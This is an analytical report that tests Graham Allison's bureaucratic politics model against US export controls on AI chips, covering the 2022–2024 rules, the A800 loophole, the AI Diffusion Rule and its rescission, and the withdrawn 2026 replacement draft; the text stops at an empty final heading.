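# The bureaucratic politics model applied to US AI chip export controls

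## The bureaucratic politics model and the agencies that control chip exports

The bureaucratic politics model explains a government's actions as the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs, priorities and amounts of power. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, set it out in 1969 as an alternative to treating a country as a single actor with one plan. US export controls on advanced AI chips are a good test of the model. The Commerce Department runs the controls but shares many decisions with the State, Defense and Energy departments, and the White House has its own staff working on the subject.

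AI chips are the processors that developers use, often by the thousand, to train and run AI models. The same chip can serve a hospital or a weapons laboratory, and Chinese developers have relied heavily on chips that American firms design. Officials in Washington therefore came to see withholding these chips as a way to slow a military rival. Perry World House, in *A Strategy of Extraction*, describes the Biden administration's aim as keeping the largest possible lead over China in critical technologies. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the method a "high fence around a small yard", meaning strict limits on a few technologies with military uses and open trade in the rest. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of Cold War export controls, argues that the set of restricted technologies tends to grow under such a policy. Historically the United States controlled as few technologies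 as it could, to avoid handicapping its own producers, and Steinfeld (2025) notes that semiconductor controls on China barely existed a decade ago. Congress renewed the legal basis for export controls in 2018 with the Export Control Reform Act, and the first broad rules on AI chips followed in October 2022.

### Three explanations of one decision

Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* gives three analyses of President Kennedy's decision in October 1962 to blockade Cuba after American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles there. Allison expanded the article into a book, *Essence of Decision* (1971), and revised it with the historian Philip Zelikow in 1999.

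An analyst using the rational actor model treats the government as one decision-maker choosing the best means to its goals. On this reading, the United States compared doing nothing, diplomacy, invasion, an air strike and a blockade in the Cuban missile crisis. It chose the blockade because this showed firmness, stopped further shipments and left Moscow to decide what to do next.

The organizational process model focuses on agencies and their routines. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and most of his advisers at first wanted a "surgical" air strike on the missile sites alone. The Air Force already had a plan for a much larger attack on Cuba, and its manuals classed the missiles as mobile, so its planners called for heavy bombing. The general in charge would promise no better than 90 percent effectiveness, and the surgical strike was dropped. The following week, after Kennedy had chosen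 the blockade, a closer look showed that moving and reassembling the missiles would take six days.

The bureaucratic politics model explains a decision by who argued for what and how much influence each person had. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, feared nuclear war and supported the blockade as a fallback. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, likened a surprise strike to Pearl Harbor. Theodore Sorensen, the president's counsel, joined them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the director of the CIA wanted the strike, but the president had more confidence in the three men who opposed it. Allison attributes the choice of the blockade mainly to that coalition and partly to the Air Force's mistaken estimate.

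### Players, stakes, power and channels

The players in the third model are individuals in official positions: the president, the heads of departments, their staffs, and the appointees and career officials below them, who frame most problems and draft most proposals. Allison also allowed for "ad hoc players" such as influential members of Congress, journalists and spokesmen for interest groups. This breadth makes the model hard to test, because if a chip company and a Senate committee both count as players, almost any result confirms it. A useful test has to confine the model to bargaining among executive officials and treat pressure from Congress or from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, as a rival explanation.

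Players' stakes include their idea of the national interest, the programs they have committed themselves to, and their own careers. Allison and Morton Halperin added in 1972 that senior officials look after the health of their organizations. Clayton quotes them in *Allison's Slow "Waltz" with Structure in Foreign Policy Analysis* as tying that health to influence, missions and capabilities. A player's power combines formal authority, expertise and backing, the skill and will to use them, and other players' beliefs about both.

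An action channel is the regular procedure for making a certain kind of decision. It determines in advance who takes part, when they enter and what advantages they have. It also determines which office carries out the decision, a point Allison thought critical.

One side may win. More often, Allison argued, groups with different goals produce a result that none of them would have chosen, and over time a policy becomes a collage of such results and blunders.

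The model's best-known claim is that where officials stand on an issue depends on where they sit, meaning the job they hold. Allison illustrated this with a dispute over the B-36 bomber, in which an admiral called the plane a bad gamble with national security and the secretary of the Air Force praised its reach. Neither position surprised anyone. Allison thought the claim was most reliable for budgets and weapons purchases. He also granted that officials bring "baggage" to a job, such as old commitments and personal loyalties, and that this can change the position they take.

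### Objections to the model

Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, answered that the president has power over the other players. Presidents choose the department heads, usually people who share their values, and can dismiss them. They also shape the action channels, the most important of which is access to the president. Krasner pointed out that in the missile crisis the secretary of defense was among the least warlike advisers, and that Robert Kennedy's office gave him no claim to a part in the decision. He also objected on moral grounds that if the bureaucracy makes policy, voters have no reason to punish the president, and leaders gain an excuse for their failures.

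Krasner conceded that bureaus can decide policy when the president is not paying attention, and that in a crisis a president may have no time to improve on the options the departments supply. He also found Allison more convincing on how governments carry out decisions than on how they make them. For example, Kennedy ordered the Navy to draw its blockade closer to Cuba, and the Navy seems not to have done so promptly, although Kennedy was watching closely. These concessions matter for chips because much of export control consists of carrying out policy through individual licenses and listings that no president has time to read.

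Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, criticized how the theory was constructed. They asked why a president who can give orders would bargain with subordinates, and found two possible reasons. Subordinates may have allies outside the executive branch, especially in Congress, and they may know more than the president does. Allison mentioned both reasons but did little with either. Bendor and Hammond also argued that officials who share a goal can still disagree about how to achieve it. In that case, analysts should look for persuasion rather than an exchange of concessions. They doubted that the blockade was a bargain, since the president and his closest associates favored it. Allison's narrative complicates this point because Kennedy at first preferred the air strike, but he may have been persuaded to change his mind without striking a deal.

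Their most damaging criticism is that the model contains so many variables, from formal authority to personality, that it can accommodate any outcome. They recommended concentrating on a few, such as hierarchy, expertise and outside political support. They also observed that the second and third models overlap, which is a practical problem in analyzing chip controls. Transport Topics, in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, reported licensing bottlenecks and staff losses during President Trump's second term at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that administers the controls. When a license application sits there for months, the cause may be an opponent's maneuver or a staff shortage.

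The theory has survived these criticisms, partly because it lacked a competitor. Hoyt, writing after the 1999 edition, still judged it the most visible and elaborated framework for how small groups make foreign policy. The criticisms also suggest when the theory should work. Bendor and Hammond cite a 1975 study by Wilfrid Kohl, which tested several models of how presidents deal with their subordinates and found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly where the president and his top aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear preference about it. Export controls also have a hierarchy with written voting rules, which the missile crisis lacked, so an analyst can read the rules first and work out who should win.

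### How the government makes a chip-control decision

Commerce licenses "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses, while State licenses munitions and Treasury administers sanctions, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*. Commerce is responsible for AI chips, and decisions about them go through three channels.

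BIS drafts changes to the Export Administration Regulations, the rules on which goods need a license for which destinations. Other departments review the draft, and BIS publishes the result in the Federal Register. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, decides whether a rule counts as "major" under the law that lets Congress review regulations. At an ordinary pace, BIS proposed the 2008 rule *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports to Entities* in June 2007, took public comments and issued the final text fourteen months later. The draft had based decisions to blacklist a foreign company on what BIS had cause to believe. The final version removed the bureau's name to make clear that an interagency committee decides.

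The official texts set votes and deadlines for licenses and listings, but none for this general review of rules. That leaves room for the National Security Council (NSC) to intervene. Its White House staff coordinates the departments on security policy, and can call them together and take a dispute to the president. Allison noticed that the national security adviser of the 1960s was in a similar position, with no statutory authority but a central place in an action channel.

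**Reviewing licenses.** An export license is government permission for a particular controlled export. President Clinton laid down the review procedure in December 1995, in *Executive Order 12981*, published in the Federal Register. Congress (2018) endorsed it in the Export Control Reform Act. The steps are these:

1. Within 9 days of registering an application, Commerce checks it, asks for missing information and refers it to the reviewing departments. State, Defense and Energy may see any application, though a department can waive its right to see particular types. (The order also named an arms control agency that later became part of State.)
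2. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and must cite law and regulation for a denial. If it gives no recommendation in that time, Commerce may treat it as having no objection.
3. If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, where all of them have representatives. The secretary of commerce appoints its chair. The chair considers the recommendations and then decides alone, within 14 days.
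4. A dissenting department has 5 days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, made up of assistant secretaries, with Commerce in the chair. This body decides by majority vote within 11 days.
5. The loser has another 5 days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, where the cabinet secretaries sit, again under Commerce's chairmanship. It too decides by majority within 11 days.
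6. A department that loses there has 5 days to appeal to the president.

The periods add up to 90 days, the order's limit for settling a case or sending it to the president. But the count pauses for several reasons, including checks on the buyer and any delay that Commerce and the applicant agree to.

Commerce's advantage is greatest at the start. Its appointee makes the first decision in a contested case, and that decision stands unless another department appeals in time. A Senate-confirmed official must sign the first appeal and the head of the department must sign later ones, so a department will probably save its appeals for cases its leaders care about. Once a case is appealed, Commerce has only one vote, and the other three departments can outvote it.

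When Clinton moved certain communications satellites and jet-engine technology from State's control to Commerce's, he also replaced the chair's sole decision at the first step with a majority vote for those goods. His message to Congress about the change is available from the American Presidency Project. The episode supports both Allison's view that channels affect results and Krasner's view that presidents design the channels.

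**Voting on the Entity List.** The Entity List names foreign parties to which exporters may not send specified US goods and technology without a license. The government may add a party, even one that has broken no US rule, if specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The End-User Review Committee decides by vote. Commerce chairs the committee, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury.

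The voting rules appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. Any member may propose a change, and the committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless all members agree to wait. Adding a name requires a majority vote, while removing a name or modifying an entry requires a unanimous one. Formally, then, State, Defense and Energy could list a company over Commerce's opposition, and any one department could keep a company on the list when the others wanted to remove it.

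That veto is limited, because a department unhappy with a vote can appeal to the same two higher bodies that hear license disputes, and then to the president. The higher bodies decide by majority, even on removals, so they can overrule a lone holdout.

Commerce keeps an advantage beyond its vote. A final decision counts as clearance by every member agency, with no further interagency review, but BIS still has to draft the amendment. The supplement sets a deadline for the vote but not for publishing the amendment. If BIS loses a vote, it could in principle still get much of what it wanted by delaying publication. This possibility bears on the later dispute over the firm Megaspeed.

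### What each office should want

The model yields predictions only if an analyst states in advance what each office is likely to want. The expectations below follow from the departments' missions, but individual officials may take different positions.

| Office | Formal part in the decision | Expected preference |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce (BIS) | Drafts rules, issues licenses, chairs the committees | Narrow controls that protect American sales |
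| Defense | Reviews licenses, votes on listings | Broad controls on anything useful to China's military |
| State | Reviews licenses, votes on listings | Controls that allies will accept, and room for diplomacy with Beijing |
| Energy | Reviews licenses, votes on listings | Tight limits on computing that could aid nuclear weapons work |
| Treasury | Votes on some listings, has no regular seat in license review | Steady economic relations and calm markets |
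| NSC staff | Coordinates the departments, has no vote | A policy that serves the president's priorities, usually with security first |

The maxim "where you stand depends on where you sit" is least definite for Commerce, the department with the most procedural power. Commerce exists to help American business, but BIS, a bureau within it, exists to restrict some of that business, and the bureau's officials gain work and standing when controls expand. The maxim could therefore predict caution about controls from the secretary's office and enthusiasm for them from BIS.

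No published study seems to apply Allison's model to the AI chip rules, though some research covers related subjects. Meijer's *Trading with the Enemy* (2016) uses 199 interviews, declassified papers and diplomatic cables to trace how Washington has balanced trade against security in its export policy toward China since 1979, but it predates the AI chip rules by six years. *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025) is the closest to this report's subject and opens with the October 2022 controls.

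### Four questions for each case

1. Did officials' views follow their office? The best evidence would be successive holders of one post, from different parties, taking the same line. Agreement between an appointee and the president who chose that appointee proves little. Much of the record also consists of unnamed officials talking to reporters, and they have reasons to flatter their own side.
2. Was the result a compromise? This requires knowing what each side asked for beforehand, then finding terms in the final decision that fall between those positions or that nobody had sought. Allison's theory allows for outright victories, but a run of them, all for the same person, would fit Krasner better.
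3. Did control of the procedure change the result? A chair's decision, a missed deadline or an unpublished listing counts as evidence if a different office in charge would probably have produced a different outcome.
4. Would a rival explanation predict the same outcome? A deliberate national strategy should produce rules that match a stated aim and stay fairly steady when personnel change. If Nvidia's lobbying is the cause, policy should move toward the company's commercial interests after it gains access to decision-makers. If Congress is the cause, officials should act when legislation or hearings threaten them. Where one of these accounts fits as well as agency bargaining does, the case cannot count in the model's favor.

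## The October 2022 rules and the updates of 2023 and 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The agency's stated aim was to keep advanced computing out of China's military modernization, nuclear weapons work and mass surveillance. Citing urgency, it issued an interim final rule, which binds exporters before the public has commented. BIS tightened the controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024. The main puzzle for the bureaucratic politics model is a loophole in the 2022 rule that let Nvidia keep selling powerful chips to China for about a year.

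### What the 2022 rule covered

Exporters now needed a license to send the most powerful AI chips, or computers containing them, to anyone in China, and BIS would normally refuse it. BIS also restricted goods bound for Chinese supercomputers and tightened the limits on 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List. Rasser and Wolf (2022) explained in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* how the chip controls reached production abroad. The government claimed jurisdiction over any AI chip this powerful if it was made with American equipment, and every chip factory uses some.

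Chinese factories making advanced chips lost access to much American chipmaking equipment. Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce who ran BIS, listed the cutoffs three weeks later at a think-tank event (CNAS, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, 2022). They were 14 nanometers or below for logic chips, which do the calculating; 18 nanometers or below for DRAM, the short-term memory; and 128 layers or more for NAND, the long-term storage. BIS was more lenient with American and allied firms that had factories in China, judging their license applications case by case.

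American individuals and companies ("US persons") also needed a license to help develop or produce such chips in China, even if they only serviced a machine already there. Estevez said he was targeting people who make decisions or work on production lines, not "the billing clerk".

An AI chip fell under the rule only if it met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions.
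- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

The number of bits matters because a chip can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, and one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers gets the same score, 600 × 8 = 4,800.

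### The A800 under the 2022 and 2023 rules

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Viperatech's *NVIDIA A800 Enterprise 80GB PCIe*. Its score is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992. It also exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions.

Nvidia then released the A800 for Chinese customers. It calculates as fast as the A100, but its lower connection speed, 400 gigabytes per second according to Nvidia's datasheet, took it outside the new chip control. Nvidia did much the same with its newer H100, whose Chinese version was the H800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that both Chinese versions stayed under the connection limit while keeping considerable computing power.

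The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped connection speed as a criterion and kept the processing score under the name "total processing performance". It also introduced "performance density", that score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. FPSBench's *NVIDIA A800 SXM4 80 GB* gives the A800's area as 826 square millimeters, so its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04.

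| Measure | A800 | 2022 threshold | 2023 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing score | 4,992 | 4,800, if connection speed also reached 600 | 4,800 |
| Connection speed (gigabytes per second) | 400 | 600, if the score also reached 4,800 | None |
| Performance density | 6.04 | None | 5.92, if the score also reached 1,600 |

Either of the 2023 tests alone would have caught the A800. BIS added the density test to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. A chip with the A800's design at a third of the size would score only 1,664, but its density would still be 6.04, so it would need a license.

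The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an exception for data-center chips somewhat below these limits. A seller could ship them to China after notifying BIS, unless BIS and the other export-control agencies objected within 25 days. BIS also extended the license requirements to the foreign operations of companies headquartered in China and, to prevent diversion, to 43 more countries. At the same time, it placed two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on the Entity List.

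### The December 2024 package

The earlier rules had concentrated on processors, but even a fast processor can sit idle if data reaches it too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) delivers data faster by stacking memory chips close to the processor. CSIS puts its speed at 3.35 terabytes per second, more than 130 times that of conventional memory. In December 2024 BIS cut off sales of HBM2E and later generations to China. Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered HBM2E, and Huawei's leading AI chips depended on HBM2E from Samsung.

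BIS also claimed jurisdiction over more foreign-made chipmaking equipment, even if its only American content was a single chip. It created a new category for tools that serve both older and advanced production lines. The distinction between older and advanced lines was hard to police. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had connected an advanced factory to an older one with an overhead track that carried silicon wafers between them, and BIS told exporters to treat such a link as a warning sign.

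The package added 140 companies to the Entity List, including chip factories that CSIS links to Huawei, as well as investment firms that had backed Chinese chipmaking. BIS singled out 16 firms in Huawei's network for tighter limits on foreign equipment.

### Who wanted what

The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) has the fullest account of the bargaining, based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, many of them unnamed. It traces the plan to Tarun Chhabra and several colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who had written reports calling for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. By 2021 they had joined the Biden administration, mostly on the NSC staff and in the White House science office. National security adviser Jake Sullivan backed them, and Biden approved the controls by early 2022.

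Several former officials called Chhabra a key architect of the policy and said he had united Commerce, Defense, Energy and State in support of it. One of those who praised him had worked at Commerce and had no obvious reason to flatter the White House staff. Without inside knowledge, Slesinger had guessed in *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars, Farewell My Concubine* in December 2022 that a small team with White House protection was behind the rule.

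The model predicts that NSC staff will put security first, but Chhabra had called for these controls before he had a government job. His office gave him the means to pursue a view he already held. His case fits Krasner's point about presidential appointments better than Allison's maxim about where officials sit.

Estevez fits the maxim even less well. He came to Commerce after more than 36 years at the Defense Department, and he said Raimondo had recruited him partly because he thought like a security official. He told the CNAS audience that "we do not balance trade with national security" and that he had backing from above to act regardless of the impact. This looks like the "baggage" Allison allowed for. Estevez did stress that the rule covered only a high-end "subset" of chips and left China free to make chips for car airbags. But he was defending a finished policy in public, so his remarks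 are weak evidence of what he had argued for in private.

In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* (2026), Estevez described the goal as keeping as big a gap as possible. He recalled a checklist for major controls that covered their purpose, likely effect, enforceability and cost to industry, the need for allies, and China's probable retaliation. He had also considered extending the Entity List to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies, but decided against it because he thought some subsidiaries were harmless and blocking sales to them could hurt American and allied markets. That reasoning is closer to what one would expect from Commerce. His decision also suggests that the head of the bureau that drafts the rules may be able to stop an idea by declining to pursue it.

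The clearest report of a dispute between departments concerns 2023. Four former officials told The Wire China that the administration had spent months debating which chips to keep from China. One person said that Commerce, under Secretary Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, but the White House and "the other three agencies", presumably State, Defense and Energy, rejected the idea. The same person said Raimondo favored the wider geographic reach and other tightening measures. She did not respond to the publication's request for comment.

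Her public statements also seem to conflict. CSIS quotes her warning to Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip around a limit to enable AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day." In December 2024 she called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand". Estevez later interpreted this to mean that China would eventually get around the controls, so they could help only while the United States kept advancing. On that reading, she could support strict rules and still doubt that they would work for long.

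Evidence about the other departments is thin. Secretary of State Antony Blinken spoke of an "intense competition" over technology ten days after the 2022 announcement, but that does not show what State had wanted beforehand. The December 2024 package exempted Japan and the Netherlands from its extended jurisdiction over equipment. This fits State's expected interest in good relations with allies, but the exemption may have come from Commerce, since Raimondo had by then taken a leading part in the chip talks with both countries. Defense and Energy appear in accounts of the 2023 dispute only as part of the group that opposed Raimondo's proposal. These accounts do not mention Treasury, so the expectation that it would want calm markets remains untested.

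### The case for a deliberate strategy

Sullivan announced the policy's aim in a speech on September 16, 2022, three weeks before the rule. He said that the United States had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023) pairs the rule with the CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden had signed in August. The act provided $52.7 billion for American chip research, manufacturing and training, and was meant to strengthen production at home while the controls held China back.

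CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, by the technology policy analyst Gregory Allen, argues in detail that the rule should be read as a single design. When news broke in early September that the government was restricting Nvidia's and AMD's best chips, critics objected that Chinese chip designers would pick up the lost sales and use the money to catch up. Allen accepted this reasoning but thought the October rule addressed the problem. The United States had also restricted Chinese designers' access to American design software and foreign factories. It had denied Chinese factories advanced American equipment, and denied Chinese equipment makers American parts. Each restriction closed a way around another. Officials trading concessions would be unlikely to produce such a consistent set of restrictions.

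Allen also explained why the rule covered all of China and not just its military. In 2015 the Obama administration had blocked sales of Intel's high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centers, but the centers kept getting them through shell companies.

Rasser and Wolf defended the timing of the rules, noting that Nvidia was about to release the H100, a large improvement on the A100, and that talks with the Netherlands and Japan had not yet produced an agreement. Acting alone was risky because Dutch and Japanese firms could build substitutes for some American equipment within months. But by restricting its own companies first, the United States could show its allies that it was willing to bear some of the cost. Estevez called this a "down payment". By the end of January 2023, the Dutch and Japanese governments had agreed to follow the American lead.

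Rasser and Wolf also considered the argument for waiting. The computing power needed to train a leading AI model was doubling about every ten months, so a cutoff might hurt China more if it came later. They replied that nobody could forecast this reliably, especially as researchers were looking for methods that needed less computing. China held large military exercises around Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit in August 2022. A former official cited by The Wire China said the exercises made the need for speed clearer but did not cause the controls.

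Deliberate strategy explains the basic decision in 2022 well, because the plan existed in advance, the president approved it, and its parts worked together. Estevez also saw continuity with the first Trump administration, which had restricted Huawei and pressed the Dutch to withhold their most advanced chipmaking machines. We would expect a national strategy to continue like this under a new president.

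But the strategy did not determine where to set the limits. Former officials recalled that Biden wanted the controls narrow and told his staff to "use a scalpel", but on the wider technological competition with China he told them to "go for the jugular". Officials who agreed with both instructions could still disagree about the A800. Welch and Schneider (2024), in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, introduced their criticism of the December package with a line calling compromise "the dumbest thing you could do". Biden's preference for narrow controls complicates the charge that the rules were a compromise, because half-measures could have come from his request for restraint rather than from a bargain between departments.

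### Why the loophole lasted a year

A technical misjudgment is the best-supported explanation for the loophole itself. Allen wrote in 2022 that the White House had used connection speed to restrict data center chips while sparing those for products such as game consoles. In a later review, CSIS judged that BIS had relied too heavily on this measure. Manufacturers could easily lower the connection speed, and AI developers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. BIS wrote in 2023 that it had learned other chips offered "nearly comparable" training capability. Thea Kendler, a senior BIS official at the time, told The Wire China that her colleagues had done their best with information that kept changing.

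BIS would be unlikely to describe a failed compromise in the Federal Register, so its explanation deserves some caution. But none of these accounts mentions anyone asking for the connection-speed condition as a concession in 2022, and BIS invited comments at the time on whether to control more chips.

Pressure from Nvidia is a weaker explanation. A former senior Commerce official recalled that the company "wanted no line to be drawn" and might have had more influence over the limit if it had taken a different approach. The 2023 rule then banned the chips Nvidia had designed for China. American equipment makers seem to have done better. One person familiar with their discussions said the companies had cooperated enough to persuade officials that narrowly targeted rules would work, and so had kept a great deal of business in China.

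Ordinary procedure explains part of the year's delay. BIS extended the public comment period, received 43 submissions on 78 topics, and worked with its technical advisory committees on new limits. It also prepared a companion rule on chipmaking equipment. Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China* (2023) reported in June that the administration was about to expand the restrictions, and the new rule came out four months later. The revision took about a year, slightly less than the 2008 Entity List rule.

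Diplomacy may also have slowed the update. Jordan Schneider, who republished Slesinger's essay around the rule's first anniversary, argued that the administration had turned away from aggressive controls after the Chinese balloon incident to steady relations with Beijing. The October 2023 rule shows that it had not abandoned them, but officials could still have delayed publication for diplomatic reasons. The rational actor model can explain such a delay as a choice about national priorities.

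The months of argument over the performance threshold fit Allison's third model better than the rest of the delay does. If the unnamed source is right, the dispute also affected the outcome, since a win for Commerce would have kept the A800 or a near equivalent on sale. Commerce lost even though it drafted the rule. But the White House was on the winning side, so Krasner's view that the president's preferences prevail would predict the same result.

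## The AI Diffusion Rule, its rescission and Nvidia's sales to China

The Biden administration announced its last major chip rule on January 13, 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to office. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended chip licensing to most of the world. The Trump administration stopped enforcing it that May. Between April 2025 and January 2026, it also changed course several times on which chips Nvidia could sell to China. These events are a hard case for a model based on bargaining among departments, because Trump was personally involved in the Nvidia decisions and his administration dismantled the NSC office that had coordinated chip policy under Biden.

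### What the rule required

The rule sorted countries into three tiers, which CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes in detail.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and Saudi Arabia | Capped, with exceptions |
| 3 | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | Licenses normally refused |

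BIS set the cap in total processing performance, the measure it had adopted in 2023. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) gives the limit for each Tier 2 country as 790 million for 2025 to 2027. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,830, so the cap allowed roughly 49,900 of them. For Nvidia's newer chips, CSIS calculated that the cap would cover about 22,000 B200s or 13,200 GB300s. A government could double its country's cap by aligning its own export controls with Washington's.

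There were several ways around the cap:

- A company in a Tier 2 country could buy up to about 1,700 H100s or their equivalent each year without a license, and these did not count toward the national total.
- Cloud companies based in the United States or another Tier 1 country could apply for trusted status and then build in Tier 2 countries outside the cap. American companies had to keep at least half of their AI computing power at home and at least 75 percent in Tier 1 countries, with no more than 7 percent in any single Tier 2 country.
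- Companies based in Tier 2 countries could apply for a national version of this status, with a limit that rose to about 320,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2027.
- Weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20 did not count at all.

Under the rule, State, Defense and Energy would review applications for trusted status alongside Commerce, giving them a say in which companies could expand abroad.

BIS also controlled model weights for the first time. Weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. The control covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about ten times the level CSIS associates with GPT-4. Developers who published their weights were exempt.

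### Who wanted the rule, and why it came so late

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented the rule as a way to keep AI from moving offshore and make sure the world's AI "runs on American rails". In *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) called the rule a compromise between controlling the technology, promoting American products and gaining leverage over other governments.

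The three goals could reflect the kind of bargain Allison described, with each department getting part of what it wanted, but one official can also hold all three. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the rule at the Defense Department, told The Wire China that more American chips abroad meant more diversion to China, but that tighter limits could leave markets open for Chinese suppliers. A Defense official who only wanted broad controls would have had little reason to mention the risk of losing markets.

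Commerce's leaders supported the rule in public. Raimondo briefed reporters on it, and Estevez defended the controls on security grounds after Nvidia attacked them (The National, *US commerce official defends Biden's AI diffusion rules after Nvidia criticisms*, 2025). Reporters do not seem to have identified a department that opposed the rule. Without knowing what each office asked for, an analyst cannot show that the final terms fell between their positions.

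The Wire China reported that officials rushed the rule out as they grew more worried about China obtaining chips through countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. According to The Washington Times (2025), Biden's team also wanted its successors to start from its blueprint. Officials who would lose their jobs on January 20 had no later chance to issue it. But companies had until May 15 to comply with most of the rule, which gave the new administration four months to change it.

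Industry opposed the rule immediately. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's head of government affairs, called it a "regulatory morass" and contrasted it with Trump's first-term policy (Breaking Defense, 2025). CSIS expected Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia to break the 7 percent limit. India and Israel complained about being left out of the top tier.

### The rescission

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, led the opposition to the rule inside the administration. He wrote on X in May 2025 that the government should stop chips from being diverted to China without blocking legitimate sales elsewhere. Five days later Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule. Nvidia and Sacks had asked for the same thing, so it is difficult to tell whether the company changed anyone's mind. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote that month of "multiple competing factions" in the administration but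 did not say which departments belonged to them.

Commerce had not removed the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, compares two versions of the press release. Commerce wrote on the web page that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF that it had "initiated" one. In both, it told exporters that enforcement staff would not apply the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

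GAO issued its decision on May 12, 2026, at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. It agreed that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, but found that the promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress before it took effect. BIS had suspended a worldwide licensing system in days with a press release, but removing the rule's text took another eighteen months.

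Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally deleted most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, including the control on model weights. BIS kept worldwide US jurisdiction over foreign-made AI chips and an exception for chip manufacturing.

### The replacement that Commerce withdrew

In May 2025 the Commerce Department promised a simpler rule. By July the administration had not decided whether to issue one, and officials in the White House and Commerce were still arguing about the broader strategy, according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule*.

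The sixth version of BIS's draft was 129 pages long and needed Lutnick's signature to leave the department. Commerce sent it to the Office of Management and Budget on February 26, 2026. Under the draft, foreign buyers around the world would have needed licenses. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* reported a simplified process for shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Freifeld's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (2026), citing a document, reported that for 200,000 chips or more, the government might have required the buyer's country to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees.

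The White House objected in public. An official told Axios that the draft did not reflect Trump's statements or the administration's policy of encouraging exports (*Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House*, 2026). Another official called it a "very, very early set of ideas", although it was the sixth version. The other agencies' comments were due on March 12, and Commerce withdrew the draft the next day without giving a reason. A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected differing views within the administration.

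This is the best evidence of an internal dispute in the episode. Commerce's position was unexpected, because the department supposedly protects American sales but had proposed controls that industry considered too strict. BIS's interest in its own mission could explain that. So could Lutnick's interest in foreign investment, since the draft would have made large chip orders a way to obtain it. The White House prevailed, as Krasner would predict.

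When BIS withdrew the draft, it also left the Diffusion Rule formally in place. BIS had intended to use the same measure to repeal parts of the rule, according to the government's regulatory agenda, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

### Nvidia's China sales, April 2025 to January 2026

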